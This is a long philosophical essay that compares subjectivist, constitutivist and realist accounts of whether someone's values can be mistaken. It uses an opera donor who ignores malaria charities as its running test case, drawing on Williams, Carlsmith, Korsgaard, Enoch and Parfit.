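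In Finlay's reconstruction, the argument starts from the meaning of "reason". Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reasons which justify an action are a kind of explanation of it, and Finlay thinks Williams adapted this idea. A reason for Owen to enlist would explain why he would be moved to enlist if he deliberated soundly, and Owen could discover this explanation himself. To find out whether he has such a reason, he needs evidence from his own psychology about what would move him. But an external reason is independent of his psychology, so nothing he found there would be evidence for one. His family might answer that he would be moved if he first came to believe that the reason existed. Finlay compares this to Baron Munchausen lifting himself out of a swamp by his own hair, because Owen could use the same reasoning to give himself a reason to do anything.

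This version doesn't assume that all motivation comes from desire, but it depends heavily on its definition of a reason. Finlay says this premise is presumably the weakest point, and suggests that a reason may instead explain why an action would be good in some respect. The donor's critic can accept that definition, because a child's life explains why giving to the malaria charity would be good, whether or not anything could move the donor to give.

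Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, doubted that the link between reasons and explanation could support Williams's conclusion. A person with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery. If someone has a reason whenever she could possibly act for it, then this person has a reason to count grass. To exclude the surgery, Williams has to add that she must be able to come to act for the reason by sound deliberation from motives she already has, but this is the conclusion he is arguing for.

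So the argument probably won't convince anyone who already believes in external reasons. But it does raise a fair question for them. If the critic has already said that it would be better if the donor helped the children and that she is hard-hearted not to, what does he add by saying that she has a reason to help?

### Mistakes by the agent's own standards

Subjectivists do not have to accept people's values as they find them. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. Idealisation here means making the person better informed, more coherent or more reflective. His examples include people with a variety of mistaken or questionable values:

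- Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without feelings, built by mischievous aliens.
- Betty is passionate about a cause. She would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a wish to impress her friend.
- Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate.
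- Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap one holiday for another that she likes better, and can end up where she started with less money.
- Harriet has a sadistic desire to see a colleague fail, and wishes that she didn't.

Hume could account for Alfred, whose affection rests on a false belief. Explaining the others takes more, because Betty has deceived herself about why she cares, Denny has failed to imagine what he knows, and Francene's preferences don't fit together.

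Two well-known theories from the 1980s try to specify what idealisation involves. In the first, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of them, free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Because the advice is for the actual person, a perfectly informed opera donor could still want her actual self to read GiveWell's reports, even though she would have no use for them herself. Railton was explaining what is good for a person, however, and he gave a different account of moral rightness.

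David Lewis defined values as the things people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so Harriet does not value her colleague's failure even though she desires it. Ideal conditions require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. The opera donor may not meet this requirement. She and Denny have both thought about the children without changing their minds, but a person can think about a dying child without imagining very much. By the same test, her critic ought to find out what the opera is like for someone who loves it.

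### Which idealised self has the last word

Subjectivists face a problem because different ways of idealising a person may produce different values. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips!" written in a special slot in its software. Programmers could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then look in the slot to check that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot. Their desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and idealisation has to settle what they value, not just uncover it. So nobody can identify the right procedure by checking that it preserves a person's values. Subjectivists also can't check the results against independent facts about value, because they deny that there are any.

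Some procedures, such as a bang on the head, are obviously unsuitable, but others are harder to judge. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now thinks the book would brainwash her, but if she read it, she would say it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether a fully informed version of her would have read the book.

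Full information may also turn a person into something alien. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines. The machines carry out a computation that he can't explain but describes as a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that the ordinary Joe can't see, or he may have become a stranger whose preferences are no longer relevant.

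The donor has this problem even without a larger brain. Suppose she could spend a year either helping at a clinic in northern Nigeria or rehearsing with the opera chorus. Either year would teach her truths she could hardly learn from reading. After the clinic she might be unable to justify her gift to the opera, while after the chorus she might be more devoted to the opera than ever. Giving her both experiences doesn't obviously help, because their order might affect what she ends up valuing.

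The donor could decide for herself which procedure to trust. Sobel discusses a proposal of this kind, which Connie Rosati calls two-tier internalism. On Rosati's account, something is good for a person only if she would care about it under certain improved conditions. Those conditions count only if, reflecting in ordinary good circumstances, she would care about what she would want under them. This stops the critic from choosing the clinic for the donor, but she might trust both the clinic and the chorus, or neither. If the choice depended instead on her idealised attitudes, she would already need a procedure to find out what they were.

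Carlsmith therefore doubts that idealised selves have any authority except what people choose to give them. But this doesn't make every verdict arbitrary. Under any reasonable procedure, Alfred would learn that his puppy is a robot, and the thirsty man would learn that his gin is petrol. If someone would give up a value under every reasonable procedure, a subjectivist can fairly call the value mistaken. If the result depends on which reasonable procedure is used, there may be no fact about whether the value is mistaken. The donor's love of opera could easily be such a case.

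### Whether rational people would come to agree

The choice of procedure would matter much less if everyone who reasoned well ended up with the same values. Michael Smith has argued that they would. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that Smith accepts most of Williams's account but adds that rational people, when they deliberate, also try to make their desires systematically justifiable. They do this by fitting their desires into a more coherent and unified set and discarding those that fit nowhere. Smith thinks this will make people's desires converge, partly because the task includes finding a set of desires that other rational creatures would also reach. In his words, "All possible rational creatures would desire alike". Reasons would then depend on what rational agents want, but not on the desires a particular agent starts with.

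If Smith is right, the donor could have a reason to help the children even though nothing she now cares about favours it, as long as rational creatures would converge on wanting such help. The critic has to show that they would converge on this particular desire, not just on some desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Joyce accepts the rest of Smith's theory of reasons but thinks that people who start with different desires would still end up with different ones.

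Hills doubts that rationality requires people to systematise their desires at all. Someone may like greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. She might conclude that she loves dogs, but she isn't irrational if she just goes on liking those three breeds. Desires also don't have to be consistent in the way beliefs do. A man with five dollars may want to give five dollars to each of two charities. He can't do both, but he would be no more rational if he stopped caring about one of them. The donor may love this opera house without loving opera houses in general, and it is hard to see what error she would be making.

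Scientists prefer a simple theory to a list of special cases largely because they think it more likely to be true. Smith's defenders could appeal to this preference, but the reason for it doesn't apply to basic desires if there are no facts for them to match. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in the comments under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. He sees good grounds for preferring simpler hypotheses about the causes of physical events, but none for preferring simpler axioms.

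The post itself concerns an even bolder form of convergence, strong moral realism, which its writer defines as the view that almost all beings, "human, alien or AI", would agree on what the universe ought to be like if they had enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world. The writer once gave this view some credence but now thinks it is mistaken. An alien could learn exactly how humans came to have their values without wanting to adopt them. Yudkowsky agrees that the alien would be unmoved. He says that a species that eats its babies, like the pebble-sorters, is concerned with something other than morality rather than mistaken about it. Another commenter replies that there would still be no neutral argument that could persuade the aliens.

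Nobody in the discussion proves that such a being is possible, but one is easy to describe, and Smith needs some principle of rationality that it violates. His view seems more promising when applied to humans. The critic and the donor belong to the same species and perhaps had similar schooling, so they may share enough for reflection to lead them to agree. One commenter observes that even a relativist can accept that nearly all humans might share the same deep values. The critic would then have an argument against most people he is likely to meet, but not against someone whose deep values differ.

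### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula aims only to make others suffer. Subjectivists have to say that he makes no mistake in wanting this, and that he has no reason to stop unless stopping would serve his aims. They can still call him cruel and lock him up, and everyone who cares about his victims has excellent reasons to do so. But many people feel certain that Caligula himself has a reason to stop, which subjectivists have to deny.

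Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man whose strange values threaten only himself. He cares in the usual way about nearly all of his future, but he "never cares about possible pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday", in a passage quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and doesn't expect the pain to hurt less, but he doesn't care about it in advance.

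Parfit thought that such a man is plainly irrational. In later work he turned cases of this kind into a general argument. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, but if subjectivism is true, somebody who had no desire to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation, would have no such reason. So subjectivism is false. This argument is harder to dismiss than the case of Caligula because it doesn't rely on any moral claim. Even people who suspect that morality is a social invention tend to think that the man has a reason to avoid the agony.

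Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which imagines the man in detail to see whether he still looks irrational. Richard Chappell sets out her reply, and disputes it, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Suppose first that the man's preferences change at midnight on Monday, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier selves arrange for his Tuesday self to suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday, so scheduling the operation begins to look like cruelty to somebody else rather than imprudence.

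Now suppose that his preferences never change, so he doesn't mind the pain even while he is having it. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has made him detached from pain at regular intervals, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. He stays calm during it, a bit like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. If he isn't really suffering on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to schedule his pain for then.

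*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy differs from the man in the original example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preferences may therefore reflect a real difference in how the pain feels, not the day of the week. Chappell asks us to imagine instead a man whose pain feels equally terrible every day, and who disregards it only when it falls on a Tuesday. This man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, using a machine that guarantees the experiences and, if necessary, makes him think that Tuesday is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

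Chappell's version removes the feature that made Indy seem sane. But Street's version, with the midnight change, is closer to what Parfit wrote. Parfit says that throughout every Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. So on Tuesday he strongly wants the agony to stop, and a subjectivist can say that he has a reason to stop it then. A subjectivist can't easily say that he has a reason on Monday to prevent it, unless his reasons on Monday can depend on his desires on Tuesday, which some subjectivists would accept. But this reply doesn't work for a man who never minds having chosen the agony, however much it hurts.

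*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* answers more directly that a fully rational person would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start caring about all his pains equally. But the man already knows that the pain will feel just as bad. If "bad" also means that the pain is worth avoiding, a Humean will ask what fact he has missed. Anyone sure that there is such a fact has a good argument against subjectivism.

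Carlsmith grants that some coherent agents could maximise suffering, eat bricks or ignore their own future agony without making any mistake relative to their values, and says that this follows immediately from the view. This is still a serious objection to it. Our reactions to such strange minds may be unreliable, since it is difficult to imagine Caligula without giving him some hidden capacity for shame. But agony is much easier to imagine, and the intuition that a person has a reason to avoid his own future agony doesn't seem to depend on misunderstanding his psychology.

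### Whether thinking well requires good values

Opponents of Williams can say that Caligula has deliberated badly, even though he has made no factual or logical mistake, because nobody who thinks properly about torture could be indifferent to what it does to its victims. Williams assumed that sound deliberation corrects people's factual beliefs and reasoning but does not give them better values. Two of his best-known critics thought this assumption was unjustified.

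Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that doubts about whether reason can motivate people depend on a prior doubt about whether it requires anything of them beyond finding means to their ends. As Finlay reports her objection, Williams can't use the claim that reason alone doesn't motivate to show that it contains no principles about what to pursue. If there were such principles, everyone able to reason would be able to act on them, and reasons based on them would count as internal. Williams replied that he had no basic disagreement with her on this point. So his argument allows that everyone may have the same moral reasons, if moral principles are part of practical reason. Korsgaard went on to argue that they are, because of what it is to be an agent.

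In 1995 John McDowell objected that someone whom no argument could reach might still come to see their reasons correctly, through something more like conversion than reasoning. His standard is the practically wise person, Aristotle's *phronimos*, whose good upbringing lets them see what matters in a situation. A badly brought-up person might be unable to reach that point of view from where they are, but that wouldn't show that there is nothing there for them to see. Williams himself accepts in *Internal and external reasons* that there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, which makes it hard for him to insist that conversion never counts.

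Williams replied that a claim about someone's reasons ought to be distinctively about that person, and that describing what a wise person would do in their place only states a general judgment about how people should be. He thought that correcting someone's facts and reasoning was different from adding moral concern, because anyone who deliberates already has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that Williams demands an argument from anyone who claims that all rational people are committed to morality, but offers none for his own claim about being informed. Sobel adds that even if everyone did want to be informed, that wouldn't make being informed part of sound deliberation. If all rational people preferred great art to cheap copies, it wouldn't follow that people deliberate soundly only in front of great paintings.

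These objections show that Williams has not proved that external reasons are impossible. But McDowell needs some way to tell a wise conversion from a foolish one. Owen Wingrave's family could say that a properly brought-up Wingrave would see the importance of military honour, and that Owen can't see it because he has read too much poetry. Most readers think the family is wrong about honour and the critic is right about the children. They can't establish this by pointing out that a well brought-up person would agree with them, because people who disagree about what matters will also disagree about which upbringing is good.

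### The verdict on the opera donor

If the donor is as first described, with no false beliefs and aims that fit together, and if no reasonable kind of reflection would change what she wants, her values are not mistaken on the subjectivist view. On this view, she has a reason to support the opera and may have none to help the children. Her critic can still call her hard-hearted, though "selfish" fits poorly because she gives $5,000 a year so that her neighbours can hear Verdi. He can also try to change her, for example by taking her to the clinic.

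Few actual donors are like this. Carlsmith describes a man named Giovanni who believes that he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent. Giovanni would give up the third if he had to choose, so by his own standards that belief is mistaken, and he may go on buying suits. Now take a donor who would lose her cash to save a child from a pond, but believes she may send the same money to the opera instead of saving a child in Borno. If she can find no difference between the two children, she also has to give up one of her beliefs. If on reflection she would give up the belief that she may send the money to the opera, her critic can call that belief mistaken without appealing to external reasons.

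But the donor may resolve the conflict as Giovanni does. She might decide on reflection, as Sinclair suggests, that it does matter whether a particular child is in front of her, and go on giving to the opera with a clear conscience. A subjectivist could not then call her mistaken just because the critic, who started from the same three beliefs, would have given up a different one.

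## The view that being an agent commits one to certain values

Constitutivists think that some commitments come with being an agent, so anyone who acts has them, whatever else she wants. Subjectivists can find nothing wrong with the donor's values because nothing in her own outlook conflicts with them, but constitutivists think subjectivists have overlooked the commitments she has as an agent. If caring about other people were one of these commitments, the donor could not dismiss it as her critic's standard, because it would already be hers.

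### Standards that come with an activity

The usual model for this view is chess. Part of playing chess is following its rules, at least most of the time. Someone who loses her queen in the first ten moves is still playing chess, though badly, but someone who moves his rook diagonally whenever it suits him and ignores his opponent's objections isn't playing chess at all.

But nobody has to play chess, and if the man with the rook has no reason to play, the rules give him no reason to move the rook in straight lines. Lyra's visitor can likewise escape the hat rule by taking their head out of the treehouse. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, says constitutivists therefore have to show both that the norms of rationality or morality follow from what agency is and that people can't opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known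 constitutivist, thinks both are true. As Michael Garnett summarises her view, anyone trying to act is already trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, and people have no choice but to act, since whatever they choose to do is an action.

Constitutivists also need to explain how people can act badly. If nothing counts as an action unless it meets the standard, nobody can act and fall short of it, and the theory gives no grounds for criticising anyone. Korsgaard's example of a house suggests an answer. A house is a shelter, and someone who asks why a house should keep the rain out hasn't understood what houses are. But a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a defective one. A cruel action might be defective in the same way, by a standard that applies to it because it is an action.

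However, a standard of this kind doesn't by itself give anyone a reason. In *Constitutivism, Moral*, Ferrero points out that a knife may be perfect as a knife, yet there may be conclusive reason to destroy it because someone could use it to kill.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard's argument, which dates from the 1990s, starts from the fact that people can think about their own desires. A dog that wants a sausage goes after it. A person who wants one can notice the wanting and ask whether to act on it. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

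1. Once someone asks whether to act on a desire, the desire alone can't settle the matter. She needs a reason, and a desire gives her one only if she endorses it on reflection.
2. To endorse or reject desires she needs principles, and these come from her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She may think of herself as a mother, a doctor or a friend, for example.
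3. She could give up almost any of these identities. But she can't do without all of them, because then she would have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. Her need for an identity doesn't come from being a mother or a doctor. It comes from being human, in the sense of being a creature that has to act for reasons. So if she takes her particular identities seriously, she must also think it matters whether creatures of this kind live up to theirs.
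5. She must therefore value her own humanity if she is to act at all.
6. Other people's humanity makes a claim on her too, so she must also value theirs.

This fits Korsgaard's earlier criticism of Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts people as rational only if the principles behind their practical identity consistently motivate them.

Practical identities also explain why some obligations feel absolute. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", Korsgaard takes them almost literally. She thinks the act would destroy the self-conception that makes their life seem worth living. The donor may feel something like this about letting her opera house close.

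Korsgaard separates having principles from having moral principles more sharply than Kant did. She agrees with him that a free will must act on a principle it can will as a law, but notes that this leaves open whom the law covers. A person could make a law of satisfying whatever desire she has at the moment, or of serving her own interests over a lifetime. A knight could make a law of defending his honour, which might oblige him to fight a duel over an insult. By itself, this argument would show only that agency commits people to having some values or other. Korsgaard needs the claim about humanity because humanity is the one identity that nobody who acts can give up.

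That claim is weaker than it looks. The donor couldn't enjoy Verdi without lungs, but she may care about her lungs only as a means. She could also regard her capacity to act for reasons as just something she needs in order to love opera. Korsgaard thinks people can't be so detached, because they treat their ends as worth pursuing and not merely as things they happen to want. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, "we express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves". The donor might reply that opera is worth pursuing because of what opera is, not because she herself is important. Korsgaard would call that a form of realism, which she rejects on other grounds. So her argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who still believes that some things are valuable in themselves.

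### From oneself to other people

The step from valuing oneself to valuing others is the most disputed part of the argument. Korsgaard admits that it can't be defended by arguing that, for consistency, if being human makes the donor important, it makes the children important too. Consistency requires the donor to accept that the children's humanity gives *them* reasons, just as hers gives her reasons, but she can accept that and leave them to act on those reasons themselves. Korsgaard adds that even if the defence worked, it would show only that the donor owes it to herself to treat the children well, not that she owes anything to them.

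Korsgaard argues instead that reasons are public. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share. Suppose someone has a sensation she can't describe in any other terms, and names it "S". If S is just whatever makes her feel like saying "S", she can never use the word wrongly, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar. A reason is a guide to what someone should do, so she must be able to go against it, and whatever lets her bind herself by a reason must also let her bind other people.

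Everyday life seems to support Korsgaard. If someone calls your name, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring them and probably want to offer an excuse. When a student asks for a meeting and a teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to be working out together what to do, rather than deciding separately and happening to agree. If you are tormenting a stranger who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would resent it and think your tormentor was obligated to stop. Korsgaard thinks you have then admitted that you are obligated to stop too, and that you could avoid admitting it only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise.

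The comparison with language probably can't support this much. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could ever learn. The parallel conclusion is that nobody can have reasons that other people could never understand. But a chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, and this gives her no reason to help him do it. Caligula can likewise understand his victims' words and why they beg him to stop, and may even enjoy their begging, without treating their reasons as his own. Korsgaard has to show that this is a mistake, not merely that most people are different.

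Samuel (2023) argues in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* that the Kantian picture of agency is too individualistic to explain the social side of morality, and proposes a social conception instead. Korsgaard's own view may be more social than her critics allow. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, a recent article in *Dialogue*, she thinks everyone values the identity of a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends, Kant's name for a community of all rational beings. Someone with that identity can't disregard other people. But an egoist will say that he doesn't have this identity and acts without it.

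### Velleman's more modest version

David Velleman makes a weaker claim, comparing actions with beliefs. Every belief aims at truth, whatever it is about, and a state of mind that didn't aim at truth wouldn't be a belief. Similarly, he thinks every action aims at making sense to the person who does it, in addition to any other aims it has. For example, someone who walks into the kitchen and can't remember why usually stops.

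Velleman, in *How We Get Along*, compares people with improvising actors who play themselves, each doing what would make sense coming from the person they really are. Actors who keep misleading one another soon can't follow the scene. Similarly, people find it easier to make sense of themselves if others can understand them, and honest cooperation is the simplest and most reliable way to achieve that. Velleman concludes that practical reasoning is "pro-moral" but doesn't require anyone to act morally.

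So agency gives morality some support but doesn't guarantee it. A man with a long history of cruelty may make more sense to himself, and to everyone who knows him, if he stays cruel. Velleman (2013), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, also accepts that different communities can have incompatible moralities, each rationally binding on its own members, though he thinks they are all variations on the same themes. The opera donor does fairly well by Velleman's standard, because her neighbours would expect someone who has loved opera for years to give to it, whereas a sudden cheque for mosquito nets would need explaining.

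A review of *How We Get Along* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a doubt about constitutivism as a whole. The view attracts people who find it mysterious how requirements could be part of the world itself. But if requirements are part of agency itself, then psychology is stranger than those people thought, and the same mystery arises about agency.

### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks what constitutivists could say to a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that supposedly makes something an agent. In Korsgaard's later work, this aim is self-constitution, or making oneself into a unified agent. If the shmagent is told that nothing counts as an action without this aim, it answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and says it is happy to perform "shmactions", which are very like actions but lack the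 aim.

The rules of chess bind people only if they have a reason to play, and that reason can't come from the rules. If agency is like chess, its standards bind people only if they have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from something other than those standards. Constitutivists therefore haven't explained where the standards get their authority.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under agency, since anyone who plays chess, quits, or pretends to play is doing something intentionally. Second, a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether to continue, but she has to use her agency to consider whether she has reason to go on being an agent. Even someone contemplating suicide is weighing reasons, and so isn't a shmagent. A being that didn't care about reasons could exist, but it couldn't ask for one. Ferrero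 says that if it happened to make the right sounds, it would be no more of a threat to the view than a parrot that had learned to recite the objection.

Perhaps the shmagent could instead take part in agency unwillingly, as a prisoner might play chess at gunpoint without caring who wins. But Ferrero thinks the prisoner is only pretending to play chess, to stay alive. People pretend for reasons, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would already be one.

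Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if nobody had a further reason to be one. Parents seem to be in a similar position, since they have to feed their children even though they may have had no good reason to become parents. But that obligation seems to come from the children's hunger and not from the definition of a parent, and Enoch could say that constitutivists can appeal only to the definition of an agent.

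Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, responds that being inescapable doesn't give a standard authority. He calls himself a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified and has tried to get rid of his own, but he still cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. Pointing out that he does care doesn't show that he should. Enoch also objects to treating the sceptic as an opponent who loses by contradicting himself. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may look foolish, but other people who write papers still need to know whether her argument is sound.

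The patriot is a good example against constitutivists who rely on human psychology, because a compulsion that people can't shake off is still only a compulsion. It works less well against Ferrero. The patriot can step back from his patriotism and judge it by other reasons, but nobody can step back from responding to reasons in the same way, because judging it would mean looking for reasons. Still, Ferrero says only that this disarms the sceptic without refuting him, and he grants that nothing guarantees that agency can justify itself.

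His defence also has a drawback, because the inescapable agency he describes is just the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. He doesn't try to derive any particular norm from it, and he reports that some philosophers think it too thin to yield substantive ones. Korsgaard's richer conception might yield some, but the richer the conception, the easier it is to imagine someone who asks for reasons without fitting it. Caligula could ask for reasons without ever valuing anyone else's humanity. If valuing it is part of being an agent, then he is a shmagent, and he can still ask why he should be an agent.

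Some philosophers settle for standards that don't bind everyone. Michael Bratman argues that the capacity to make plans underlies much else that people care about, including governing their own lives over time and acting together with others, so anyone who rejects the norms of planning must give up a great deal. But he accepts that these norms have authority only for people who have a reason to govern themselves. In *Demystifying Normativity*, Gerritsen (2022) explores how norms could get their authority from commitments that people happen to have, such as desires and aims. Views like these can apply to almost anyone with a life to organise. But they don't help the donor's critic much, since a person can plan decades of gifts to the opera without breaking any norm of planning.

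### Whether the donor is committed to helping

If only agency in Ferrero's thin sense is inescapable, almost everyone whose values the critic wants to call wrong meets its standards. The donor and Caligula both act for reasons and can say what those reasons are. Someone who fell far short, perhaps by never taking any means to her ends, would hardly be an agent. She therefore wouldn't be failing at agency, just as the man with the rook isn't playing chess and so can't be losing.

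If every agent must also value her own humanity, a few more people have mistaken values. The man who ignores his own agony on Tuesdays, for example, seems to treat himself as worthless on those days. On this view, Caligula's values are mistaken only if Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing that of others works. If it does, he violates a standard he is already committed to, and his critics can tell him so without first persuading him to care about his victims.

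Even then, the donor is harder to fault. She torments nobody, and paying for an opera season is one way of treating her neighbours as people who matter. Korsgaard says little about what valuing humanity requires, and she doesn't claim that it always overrides the obligations of a person's narrower identities. On her view, a call for help gives the donor a reason to help, but the donor may decide, rightly or wrongly, that other reasons outweigh it. Valuing each person's humanity is also different from promoting the impartial good, which involves adding up everyone's wellbeing. Kant thought that people must help others but left them much freedom over whom to help and how much.

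If thinking about the children doesn't change what the donor wants, she may still count their danger as a reason to help but care more about the opera. In that case, her critic can't use Korsgaard's argument to show that she has weighed the two wrongly. But if she doesn't see their danger as a reason at all, she values humanity in herself and her neighbours but not in the children, which is a mistake on Korsgaard's view. She could correct it by sending a small part of the $5,000 to Borno, or perhaps just by seriously considering the children's claim, and still give most of the money to the opera.

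## The view that some values are wrong whatever anyone thinks

Constitutivists can criticise the donor only for breaking commitments she already has, but realists about reasons don't need to find any such commitment. They think some things are worth wanting and others worth avoiding, and that a person who fails to see this is mistaken, however well her aims fit together. On their view, the danger to the children could be a reason for her to give to the malaria charity even if nothing in her outlook, or in what it is to be an agent, would lead her to care about it.

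Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and David Enoch are among the best-known defenders of this view. Parfit (2001) separates what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. If Parfit wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. Williams would agree about the canal, but Parfit thinks that facts can give people reasons even if they don't connect with anything those people care about. For example, he holds that the fact that smoking is likely to shorten our lives gives us a reason not to smoke, even if we don't care about living long (reported in Kantymir 2016, *Varieties of Objectivity*).

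Scanlon also thinks that desires don't settle what people have reason to do, but he uses the word "irrational" more sparingly. In his view, a person is irrational if she fails to respond to reasons she recognises, while someone who doesn't recognise a reason may simply be wrong about it. So he could call the donor mistaken without calling her irrational. Parfit is harsher, because he thinks that once people know the relevant facts, as the donor has all along, it is rational for them to want whatever they have most reason to want.

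Enoch calls his version robust realism. He holds that truths about reasons don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that they aren't restatements of truths from psychology or any other science. The donor's feelings can still matter, because the pleasure she and her neighbours take in opera is a fact that may give her a good reason to support the opera house. Realists deny only that her feelings decide which facts count as reasons.

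### What realism leaves open

Realism implies that some account of what is worth caring about is correct, but not which one. Peter Singer, who came to accept objective moral truths late in his career, is a utilitarian. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A realist could also believe that great music is worth promoting for its own sake and that the donor has her priorities right.

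An effective altruist who argues "there are moral facts, so you ought to buy bed nets" has therefore left out a step. In an interview published as *#25* (2025), Chappell says he doesn't expect everyone to agree with utilitarianism but does "kind of" expect people to agree with the core claims of effective altruism, which he thinks are much harder to reject reasonably. He may be right, but to show it he needs arguments about what matters, such as Singer's drowning child, and realism doesn't supply them.

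On this view, common morality can be wrong too. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, argues that discrimination against women would still be wrong in a society where everybody approved of it, because the members of that society would be missing something important. For the same reason, the first opponent of slavery in a slave society is right before she has persuaded anyone. Nor can the critic show that the donor's values are wrong just by pointing out that they would shock her neighbours.

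### Whether people already assume that moral facts exist

Enoch thinks most people are already realists in practice, and he offers a test based on a joke he borrows from Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. A man says he is glad he grew up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. The child's remark is funny because his only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it, and he would lose that reason if he liked it. The man's remark isn't funny, because slavery would still be wrong if he approved of it.

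The test gives a less clear result for the opera donor. Suppose she says she is glad her parents took her to *Tosca*, because otherwise she would have wasted her money on mosquito nets. This sounds like a rather dark joke. Now suppose her critic says he is glad he met some effective altruists, because otherwise he would have wasted his money on donations to the opera. Some people will find this sensible, while others will think he sounds a little like the child.

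Even a clear result would show only what people assume. Enoch points out that religious beliefs may pass the same tests, since many believers think their doctrines would be true even if nobody accepted them, but it doesn't follow that any religion is true. In his terms, moral talk "aspires to objectivity", but whether there are any objective moral facts is a separate question, and error theorists think there are none.

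### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch's main argument for such facts starts from how people make decisions. When someone deliberates about whether to go into law or philosophy, he says, it feels like "trying to make the right choice" rather than an arbitrary one. Similarly, the donor may wonder whether the opera really deserves her money this year. She already knows that she loves it, so she seems to be asking about something else.

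*An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* compares this with a well-known argument about mathematics. Scientists can't do without numbers, and some philosophers conclude that we should therefore believe that numbers exist. Enoch argues that people who deliberate can't do without facts about reasons. McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, set out his argument in six steps, which go roughly as follows:

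1. Suppose it would be irrational to give up a certain project, and the project would lose its point unless we trusted a certain way of forming beliefs. Then we are justified in trusting that way of forming beliefs.
2. It would be irrational to give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberating would lose its point unless we trusted the assumptions we naturally make when we do it.
4. So we are justified in trusting those assumptions.
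5. One of them is that there are facts about what we have reason to do, which don't depend on our attitudes.
6. So we have some justification for believing in such facts, although other considerations could outweigh it.

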